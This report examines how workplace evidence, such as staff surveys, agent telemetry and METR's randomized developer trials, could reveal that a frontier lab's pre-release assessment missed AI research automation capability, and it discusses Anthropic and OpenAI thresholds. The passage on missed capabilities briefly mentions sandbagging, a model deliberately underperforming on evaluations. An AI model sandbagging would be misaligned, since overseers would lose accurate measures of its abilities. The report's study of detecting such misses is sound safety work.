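# Developer productivity data as after-the-fact evidence of AI research automation

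## What a missed AI research capability is, and how workplace data could reveal it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems. This work includes writing code, launching and monitoring training runs, analyzing results and, in the most advanced form of automation, choosing which research to pursue. Companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, already give their researchers AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. They also assess new models, usually before release, to judge how much of the research such agents could take over. These assessments can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. A missed capability is an ability that the developer judged absent, or below some level, when the model already had it. Statisticians call this error a false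 negative.

Once staff start working with a model, other evidence accumulates. Employees form opinions about how much faster they work, software tools log what they do, and researchers can time their work with and without AI. This evidence doesn't exist on the day of the assessment, but it might later show that the assessment was wrong.

Developers care about such misses because research automation can speed itself up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez explains that a model that takes over a large share of the coding and experiments brings the next model sooner, that model does still more of the work, and each round leaves less time to check a new model's safety before it helps build its successor. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework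 for managing catastrophic risk, gives the related reason that faster AI research alone could very quickly bring on every other danger in the policy, including biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement alongside biological and cyber capabilities, and cites new challenges for human control.

### The thresholds that a missed capability can cross

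Both companies tie their precautions to warning thresholds, which are levels of capability or speed-up that trigger stronger scrutiny or safeguards. Under version 3.4 of its policy, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to automation.

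Anthropic counts progress as acceleration only if it observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

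Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective scale-up. Two such years compound to 81-fold, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold scale-up in a single year. Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not give twice the progress. In the example, if computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach 81-fold, which means making three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. A company whose researchers got through twice as much work could therefore still be well short of doubling its rate of progress.

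The wording of the threshold has changed over time. The February 2026 version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic (2026) settled on faster progress in an April revision. Older versions, from March 2025, also had a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, separate from dramatic acceleration. A model would reach it when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In the current text, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter safeguards. Acceleration can become substantial long before AI fully replaces researchers. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that possibility.

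OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. For self-improvement, the April 2025 version of the framework gave two alternative tests of the Critical level, which a critic quotes in the LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The first, which OpenAI labeled a leading indicator, was a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second, which it labeled a lagging indicator, was a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

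A leading indicator moves before a capability has had its effect, and a lagging indicator moves only afterward. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires generational improvements to take one-fifth as long as they did in 2024, sustained for "several months." OpenAI gave four weeks as an example of the shortened interval, which implies about twenty weeks per generation in 2024. If "several months" means three, a company at that pace would have trained three new generations, and made more than a year of 2024-style progress, before it met the test. The post argues that the leading indicator also comes too late, because it requires a model that already outperforms the best human researchers. The post also objects that OpenAI defined neither a generational improvement nor the number of months. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording allows earlier action because a forecast is enough to cross the company's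 threshold, though a forecast is also easier to dispute.

The post's remedy is to halt development when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The proposal depends on evaluators still being able to measure the time horizon.

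### Why tests no longer settle the matter

For years, developers' standard way to rule out a capability they feared was to test the model on easier tasks. A model that failed these tasks was very unlikely to have the capability, but passing them didn't show whether a model had it.

Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4.5. Its tests for research autonomy included hard software-repair problems, optimizing a kernel, training a small language model, reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot and writing a novel compiler. In the *System Card* (2025) released with the model, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the threshold scores set in advance for a straightforward rule-out. It still concluded that the model fell short of AI R&D-4, partly because none of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of its coding agent believed the model could fully automate an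 entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic expected that models would soon solve every well-defined short task that experts can, and that assessments would rely more on expert judgment. With Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it described a confident rule-out as "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

METR's tests ran into the same ceiling. In January 2026, METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its enlarged task suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra was calling the benchmark nearly saturated. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because evaluators are estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time. When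 the model rarely fails, the data put a lower bound on that estimate but barely limit how high it could be. METR had also estimated, rather than measured, how long people take on many of the longest tasks. A developer cannot tell from an interval this wide whether a model is just below a threshold or well past it.

METR has since built harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports new evaluations of public models, and the rest of its title describes those capabilities as harder to measure. The new suite's tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the old one's, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did much worse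 on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those failures are evidence against full automation, since choosing what to study and how to study it is part of research. They are weaker evidence against acceleration, because a company can speed up a great deal with agents that only code and run experiments while people still make those choices. The harder tests also take longer to score, because a person has to read the answers.

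In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favor tasks with mechanically checkable answers and so exaggerate what models can do in messy real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, which he reads as showing that AI handles much shorter tasks than forecasts built on METR's chart predicted. If he is right, benchmarks overstate capabilities more often than they miss them. But the same benchmark can overstate how well a model handles a poorly specified week of work and also run out of hard questions before it detects a sharp gain in experiment throughput.

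An assessment can also miss a capability even when its questions are hard enough. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. When it assessed Opus 4.5, Anthropic considered it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding, the software around a model that feeds it information and manages its steps, might not be far from AI R&D-4. Engineers can build that software months after the assessment. OpenAI lists sandbagging, in which a model intentionally underperforms, among the problems it is working to evaluate. A doubled rate of progress happens across a company over many months, so no score from a single model in a test environment could establish it.

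### Surveys, telemetry and randomized trials

The easiest workplace evidence to collect is a survey. A company can ask staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, or how many times faster they work with it. But people are poor judges of their own speed, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded. For *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Asking what people would give up may produce more careful answers than asking for a speed multiplier, although nobody at OpenAI had to make the trade.

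Telemetry is data that tools record automatically, such as merged code, agent sessions and computing spend. It covers everyone and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the same November report, OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use of agents in October at $2,400 at the list prices outside customers pay, up 62 percent from September. It also estimated how often agents finished real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Spending shows how much staff use agents. The completion rates come closer to showing what agents can do, but only on the tasks that researchers chose to give them.

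Randomized trials can help estimate what would have happened without AI, which surveys and logs leave unclear. An experimenter randomly assigns which tasks a developer may do with AI and compares the completion times. The result is a speed uplift, the time the tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. If tasks take six hours without AI and four with it, the uplift is 1.5. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. Trials take months to recruit for and run, and agents have made task times harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers who now run agents on several tasks at once, so the hours spent on any one task no longer have a clear meaning. METR has looked at automated analysis of agents' transcripts as an alternative.

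### From a capability to published evidence

This data can show a new ability only after staff adopt the model, their work changes, the changed work makes research faster, and someone publishes the result. The detection delay is the time from the ability's arrival until the people who must act have evidence of it. Every stage lengthens this delay, and some stages also distort the signal.

Adoption is uneven because researchers need access, tools and some practice in deciding what to delegate. At OpenAI in October, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agent time a day, nearly ten times the median. If the heaviest users have found something that works, an average over all staff will hide it until the others catch up. But heavy use can just as easily be waste. A monthly jump in spending could also come from either a better model or people learning to use the one they had.

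Workplace data can overstate research progress when AI changes how people work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished agent work can need substantial human correction, and that more measurable activity does not by itself establish faster science. Time saved on code may go into reviewing code, or into experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Some of those experiments are worthless and a few are valuable, but a tally of completed tasks counts them equally. The data can also understate progress when a tool helps people abandon a bad idea early, because the logs then show less output even though the research is better.

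Large individual gains in productivity lead to smaller gains in research speed. Experiments have to wait for computing power however quickly someone wrote their code, and agents help with some parts of the job far more than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of attempts at monitoring training runs, but in 25 percent of attempts at writing code for inference and serving stacks, the software that runs finished models. If the second kind of work holds a project up, speeding up the rest brings the finish date forward only a little. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported very large speed-ups as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because an individual's gain does not amount to the same acceleration for a whole company.

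The rate of AI progress is the closest measure of what Anthropic's threshold describes, but it takes a long time to estimate. An analyst has to fit a trend across several models, then separate AI's contribution from that of computing power, hiring or a good idea that would have come anyway. OpenAI sorts its evidence into inputs to research, the research process and its outputs, which is also roughly the order in which changes appear. Spending on agents changes within weeks and task completion over months, while model improvement shows up last.

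The final delay comes from the company that holds the data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal test suites, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and its staff survey. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended heavier redactions in a later METR report on the company. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the exact causes of a speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument has force, but it also means that outsiders may get the least detail when acceleration is greatest. The redacted report appeared in November 2026, about three months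 after Anthropic had judged its models to be below the acceleration line, and put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace.

These stages make the evidence lopsided. Productivity data records only abilities that staff have found and put to use, so a strong signal, if the measurement is sound, shows that an ability exists, while a weak one has many possible explanations. As an invented example, suppose an analyst gives a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose also that a model above the threshold produces a clear productivity signal within three months 40 percent of the time, and that a model below it produces a false signal 10 percent of the time. Because a signal is four times as likely from a model above the threshold, it raises the analyst's estimate to about 63 percent, but three months without a signal lowers the estimate only to about 22 percent.

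Telemetry that logs failures as well as successes is somewhat better evidence. When OpenAI's agents fail three times out of four at a kind of task that researchers keep giving them, the record is direct evidence of a limit, at least with the tools and instructions they had. This is the strongest part of Naam's case, but it doesn't cover tasks that nobody thought to delegate. The evidence also improves with time. If a model over the threshold had a 90 percent chance of producing a clear signal within a year of heavy use, seeing none in that year would lower the same analyst's estimate to about 5 percent. By then, the developer would probably have trained several newer models, and the lack of a signal from the old one would be little evidence about them.

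## The 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work through ordinary tasks on open-source software and randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI. On average, the tasks took longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterward that AI had saved them time. METR published both findings in July 2025. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 models on one kind of work, so it may not apply to other models or other work. The programmers' mistaken belief is a reason for caution about any survey in which staff estimate how much AI helps them.

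### The earlier trial of GitHub Copilot

Before METR's trial, the most familiar figure for the effect of AI on programming came from a much simpler experiment. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. They randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a person types. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web as usual. The researchers timed each participant from creating a copy of the assignment until the code first passed all twelve automatic tests.

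Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 21 to 89 percent. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, this single exercise produced the productivity figure repeated most often in the work the review covers.

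Using one task made the timing precise and kept participants from picking easy work, but it also limited how far the result could be generalized. The task was small, came with the tests that defined success and, as METR's researchers later pointed out, probably resembled much of the model's training data. Peng and colleagues cautioned that gains might differ in large shared projects, and they did not study code quality.

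Trials inside companies found smaller gains. One covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a one-person software team, the average gain was 26 percent, concentrated among junior staff. *Vibe Coding* treats this as roughly half the Copilot figure, but the two percentages use different units. The Copilot figure is a 55.8 percent cut in time, which makes someone about 2.26 times as fast, while a 26 percent gain in output is only 1.26 times as much. The company trial also counted pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), and people can produce more of those by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

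### How METR ran its trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) wanted to study real work using a measure that was harder for AI to inflate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they defined each task before anyone knew whether the developer could use AI for it, then measured how long it took.

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large, popular projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and had made about 1,500 changes each. The average project had 1.1 million lines of code, and its reviewers held contributions to a high standard. The developers chose bugs to fix and features to add that they wanted to work on anyway, and broke larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could. METR paid them $150 an hour because a bonus for each finished task might have encouraged them to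 split tasks into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. If so, they could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, they could use ordinary web search but not generative AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent can search a project, edit files and run commands, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied the subscriptions and half an hour of training. The data run from February to June 2025, but the developers completed most of the tasks in February and March.

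The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. They reported their own active time, including any changes they made after another contributor had reviewed the code. They also recorded their screens, which let the researchers check the reported times. On the tasks where a comparison was possible, the estimated slowdown was 25 percent based on the length of the recordings and 24 percent based on the developers' own figures.

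To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. A is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The constant α sets the general level, δ describes how closely actual times follow forecasts, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The effect of AI is β. Because the equation uses logarithms, allowing AI multiplies the expected time for a task with a given forecast by e^β, which is a percentage change of e^β − 1. A β of about 0.17 therefore means 19 percent more time.

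The equation includes the forecasts because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had expected those tasks to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Comparing average times alone makes developers look 34 percent slower with AI, but comparing tasks with similar forecasts reduces that to 19 percent. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not have influenced them.

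METR (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of +2 to +39 percent for the slowdown, which barely excludes zero. The interval widened somewhat when Becker and colleagues tried a method that also accounts for chance in which developers took part.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that the trial violates an assumption its analysis depends on. The stable unit treatment value assumption requires that allowing AI on one task has no effect on how long any other task takes. In METR's trial, the same person did tasks with and without AI allowed, chose their order after seeing the assignments and sometimes worked on several at once. A developer who learned something from an AI on Monday could have finished a no-AI task faster on Tuesday, which would make AI look less useful than it was. The objection is a good reason not to rely on the exact size of the slowdown,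 but spillovers would have to be very large to turn the 20 percent time saving that developers reported into a 19 percent increase.

### What the developers believed

Becker and colleagues collected four sets of beliefs about AI's effect on speed. The developers forecast the effect on each task before the coin flip and estimated the overall effect after the study. Economists and machine learning experts also predicted the result, using detailed descriptions of the trial and with a small payment for accuracy. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. A speed uplift below 1 means AI made the work slower.

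| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 | 1.32 |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 | 1.64 |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 | 1.61 |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 80 | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 119 (102 to 139) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers' later estimate implies 80. They underestimated the time by 39 minutes and believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. If the true effect were at the lower end of the confidence interval, the task would have taken 102 minutes, and their estimate would still have been 22 minutes too low.

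The developers probably did not forget how long the work had taken, since they had been writing the times down. A developer who remembers the 119 minutes and still thinks AI saved 20 percent must believe that the task would have taken almost 149 minutes without it. The error may therefore be in the estimated time without AI, which nobody observes. Anthropic's later staff surveys depend on the same kind of guess.

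The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most, even though they misjudged its overall effect. On tasks where they predicted that AI would save a third or more of the time, they did not work more slowly with it, and the slowdown grew as the predicted savings shrank. A survey that asks where AI helps most may therefore be more useful than one that asks for an overall speedup multiplier.

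*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this result with the Copilot trial. METR's developers overestimated their gain, while the Copilot trial's freelancers underestimated theirs, guessing 35 percent when they had saved about 56 percent of their time. If the freelancers meant 35 percent more work per hour, their error was larger than those numbers suggest, because that equals only about 26 percent less time. They would then have estimated an uplift of 1.35 when the real one was 2.26, while METR's developers estimated 1.25 when the real one was 0.84. Because the errors run in opposite directions, no single correction factor could fix both sets of estimates.

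Both errors may still come from people reporting what they expected of the tool more than what they had experienced. In the Copilot trial, the group that had never used the tool also guessed a 35 percent productivity gain on average, after watching a one-minute demonstration. METR's developers expected to save 24 percent of their time and, after dozens of hours of work, still thought they had saved 20 percent. Neither trial was designed to test this explanation.

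### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and could not tell whether the other ten did. They had too few tasks to compare subgroups reliably, and they warn against relying on any single part of this analysis.

The developers' optimism about AI is one of the five likely causes of the slowdown. They could always have chosen to work without AI, so the slowdown means that they used it where it did not save time, either because they misjudged it or because they wanted something else from it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial ended. The researchers could not tell whether developers were giving up speed for ease.

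Three other likely causes were that the developers knew their projects very well, that the projects were large and complex, and that much of the knowledge needed to contribute was unwritten. The slowdown was greater on tasks where developers rated their own experience highly or needed no outside documentation. In contrast, one developer using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

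The remaining likely cause is that the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's code suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4 percent waiting for it. They spent less of their time writing code and searching for information than on tasks without AI, but they spent that time prompting and checking instead, and were idle somewhat more.

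One participant, Domenic Denicola, maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He reports that the agent kept ignoring conventions used in neighboring files, so he had to check its work continually. A batch of tests that he had expected to write in an hour took him 4 hours 20 minutes. He found it more engaging to turn repetitive work into a game with the agent than to type it out, but he doubts that it was faster. He also warns against drawing conclusions from single tasks, because he had misjudged tasks both with and without AI. The screen recording may also have affected his times, since it kept him from drifting off to other things whether or not he was using AI.

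The trial's result for experienced Cursor users can mislead because it depends on one or two developers. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, and the slowdown was similar for those who had and those who had not. The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of experience worked roughly 25 percent faster with AI, which seemed to show that practice helps. After the paper appeared online, a second developer said that he had misreported his experience and in fact had more than 100 hours. His tasks had taken longer with AI, and including them brings the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero. Denicola thinks an agent is not hard to learn and doubts that inexperience explains much of the slowdown.

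It is also unclear whether developers did more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47 percent more code relative to the forecast time, but that difference could easily be chance, and more code is not necessarily more valuable. Developers who said that their tasks had grown under AI had a smaller slowdown than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown. The data also don't show how much a better setup would have helped. Ordinary use of Cursor draws only a few thousand tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from a model, and running many attempts in parallel and keeping the best might have made the tools more reliable.

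The evidence goes against several flaws in the trial that could have caused the slowdown. Developers who used comparable editors for both kinds of task still took 24 percent longer with AI. The researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Developers who completed every assigned task were 21 percent slower with AI. Some code was not reviewed during the study, so the researchers had to estimate the missing time, but even extreme assumptions about it kept the slowdown between 14 and 23 percent. Other versions of the equation used to estimate the slowdown gave similar results, and most developers used models that were among the leading ones at the time.

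### Did AI fail to help programmers in general?

In a post on communicating its research, METR (2025) explains that while preparing to publish, it worried readers would conclude that AI tools were not generally capable or useful. The paper on the trial lists claims that its evidence does not support, including that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers, that it fails to help in other fields, and that better ways of using the same tools could not have saved time even in this setting.

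The trial's own results are a reason for caution about generalizing the slowdown. A quarter of the developers did not work more slowly with AI, and the causes that the researchers think most likely are much weaker in other settings. Someone starting a new project, or learning an unfamiliar one, lacks the knowledge that made these developers so hard to speed up. The company trial found its gains mainly among junior staff, which is consistent with this explanation. Copilot may have more than halved the time for a small standard exercise in 2022, and Cursor may have lengthened expert maintenance work in 2025, without contradiction, because the developers and tasks differed as well as the tools.

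The trial undermines the practice of applying a productivity figure from one setting to another. Experts who had read a description of the projects predicted time savings of almost 40 percent, but the developers worked more slowly with AI.

### Did the result put AI research automation far off?

METR told developers it was running the trial partly to learn when models might greatly speed up AI research. The slowdown it found among skilled programmers is weak evidence that automated research is many years away, partly because of whom the trial studied. Research at an AI company involves plenty of short-lived code for new experiments, where an awkward style is acceptable. Denicola says the agents' faults matter less in new or throwaway projects like these. The trial also left out code review, design discussions and anything that was not programming.

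The trial overlapped little with AI research. Of the 246 tasks, 40 came from four named machine learning projects: Flair, scikit-learn, GPT-NeoX and Transformers. Some of the anonymous projects may also have involved machine learning. The other projects included a compiler for the Haskell programming language and a JavaScript mathematics library. The maintainers also lacked the access to AI tools that a research laboratory gives its staff. Denicola, for example, worked on the Chrome browser at Google, where company policy barred him from most leading coding tools, so he had tried AI mainly on weekends. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using agents in their daily work.

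The trial's participants also worked with an agent on one task at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out as a preview only in late February 2025, after the trial had begun. To maximize his output now, Denicola would write detailed instructions, run all nine of his AI-allowed tasks at once and review the results as they arrived. If an agent wasted half an hour, he would lose very little time. Working this way could greatly increase his output even if each task, timed separately, still took longer than it would by hand.

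Some of the laboratories' work resembles the work in the trial. It involves large codebases, demanding reviewers and experts whose knowledge no one has written down, so the same obstacles would apply. If a company had concluded in spring 2025, from its engineers' own reports, that AI was already making them much faster, this trial would have been a good reason to doubt it.

But the lack of a speed-up did not mean that the models lacked ability. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on agents that worked alone on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote code that did what the task required but that maintainers could not use as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. This supports Naam's complaint about benchmarks with mechanically checkable answers. It also shows that the models could already do the core of the work when experts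 gained nothing from using them, so timing only the experts would have missed that ability.

The measurement also became dated quickly. By the time the paper appeared in July, Anthropic had released the stronger Claude 4 Opus, and Becker and colleagues wrote that better models might soon speed up developers in the same setting. METR later estimated that ten of the same developers took 18 percent less time with AI, but the interval included no effect and there were serious problems in how people and tasks entered the data.

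## The repeat trial that developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined

In August 2025, a month after reporting that AI tools had slowed developers down, METR began a repeat trial to see whether newer tools had changed the result. As before, developers chose their own tasks on open-source projects, and a random draw decided which tasks they could do with AI. But during 2025 more developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and some no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so they turned down the trial or left out the tasks best suited to AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results on February 24 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they considered them unreliable.

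### The raw estimates

The repeat trial covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer or less mature. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and METR paid them $50 an hour, a third of what it had paid before.

The table compares the first trial's result with the new estimates in METR (2026). Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

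| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Repeat trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Repeat trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's data rule out that AI made no difference. The estimate for the new developers is more precise because there were many more of them. Weighting the two groups' estimates by their precision gives an overall time reduction of about 6 percent, with an interval from roughly 16 percent less time to 5 percent more.

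The gap between the returning and the new developers is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, it is the opposite of what the first trial suggests. Large, mature projects were a likely cause of that trial's slowdown, so the new developers, who worked on smaller and newer projects, should have gained more from AI. Their estimated gain was smaller.

The change from +19 to −18 percent is a little more than two standard errors if we treat the two trials as independent. The evidence that AI's effect had improved since early 2025 is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that AI saved time at all. But the comparison is rough, because the earlier figure covers all 16 original developers and the later one covers only the ten who came back, who may not have been typical.

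### Developers and tasks missing from the data

In early 2025, developers gave up little by letting a coin flip decide whether they could use AI. By late 2025, many of them expected AI to save them a great deal of time, and METR had more trouble recruiting and keeping developers. When METR invited back one developer from the first trial, they wanted to help update the data, "but also I really like using AI!" METR concluded that it was systematically missing the developers who expected the most from AI.

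Developers who took part could still hold back tasks, and in surveys 30 to 50 percent of them said they had left some out because they did not want to do them without AI. This is a share of developers, so it doesn't measure how much work was missing. METR thought that the selection affected a minority of developers and a minority of tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing data probably came from the most active users of AI.

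One new developer admitted to avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Submitting such a job means spending two hours on it half the time and 20 hours the other half, an average of 11. If METR paid for all the time spent on submitted tasks, the developer would earn an average of $550 for working nine more hours than the job would take outside the trial. That is about $61 for each extra hour, compared with about $183 at the first trial's rate. The pay cut therefore weakened the incentive to submit the tasks on which AI helped most. METR agrees that lower pay contributed to the problem, but based on its interviews and surveys, it thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

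Developers withheld tasks before the coin flip, so the comparison among the submitted tasks is still fair, but the result describes only those tasks. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those left out.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that developers submit 60 percent of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and that AI cuts the time for this work to 0.95 of what it was. They withhold the other 40 percent, on which AI cuts the time to 0.4. If s is the share of work submitted, a is the time ratio for submitted work and b is the ratio for withheld work, the ratio for all of their work is:

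R = s·a + (1 − s)·b = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73

The developers save 27 percent of their time overall, but the trial can estimate only a, the saving on the work they submit, so METR would measure a saving of 5 percent. The true speedup is 1.37 times, and the measured one is 1.05 times. The estimate is too low by (1 − s)(b − a), or 22 percentage points here, where s is the share of work submitted and b is the saving on the rest. The error grows with the share of work that developers withhold and with how much more AI helps on that work.

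METR calls its estimates a likely lower bound on AI's true effect. This doesn't follow from the selection alone, because it also depends on developers being able to tell where AI helps. If the developers in the example were wrong, and the withheld work took 1.1 times as long with AI, all of their work together would take 1 percent longer, while METR would still measure a 5 percent saving. The first trial's developers misjudged AI's overall effect, but they were better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps, which is what matters here. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size can't be checked from the data.

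### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

METR also found problems that arose after randomization. It considered them less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but some of them damage the comparison itself.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose a developer forecasts two hours for every task. Without AI, half of the tasks take one hour and half take three, for an average of two. AI cuts the time for every task by 20 percent, so the average with AI is 1.6 hours. If the developer abandons half of the three-hour tasks that have to be done without AI, the remaining tasks done without AI average about 1.67 hours, and AI appears to save only 4 percent. Adjusting for the forecasts would not help, because they were all the same.

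Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. Some developers told METR that they did unrelated work while an agent was running. For a task that would take 100 minutes by hand, a developer might spend 20 minutes instructing an agent, do other work for an hour while it runs, then spend 20 minutes checking the result. Logging all 100 minutes would show no time saved, while logging only the developer's own 40 minutes would show a 60 percent saving. Neither figure is quite right if the interruptions slow down the other work. If that other work is a trial task on which AI is not allowed, the interruptions make that task look slower, which exaggerates AI's benefit. Recht's objection to the first trial, that AI use on one task can affect the time taken on another, is stronger here.

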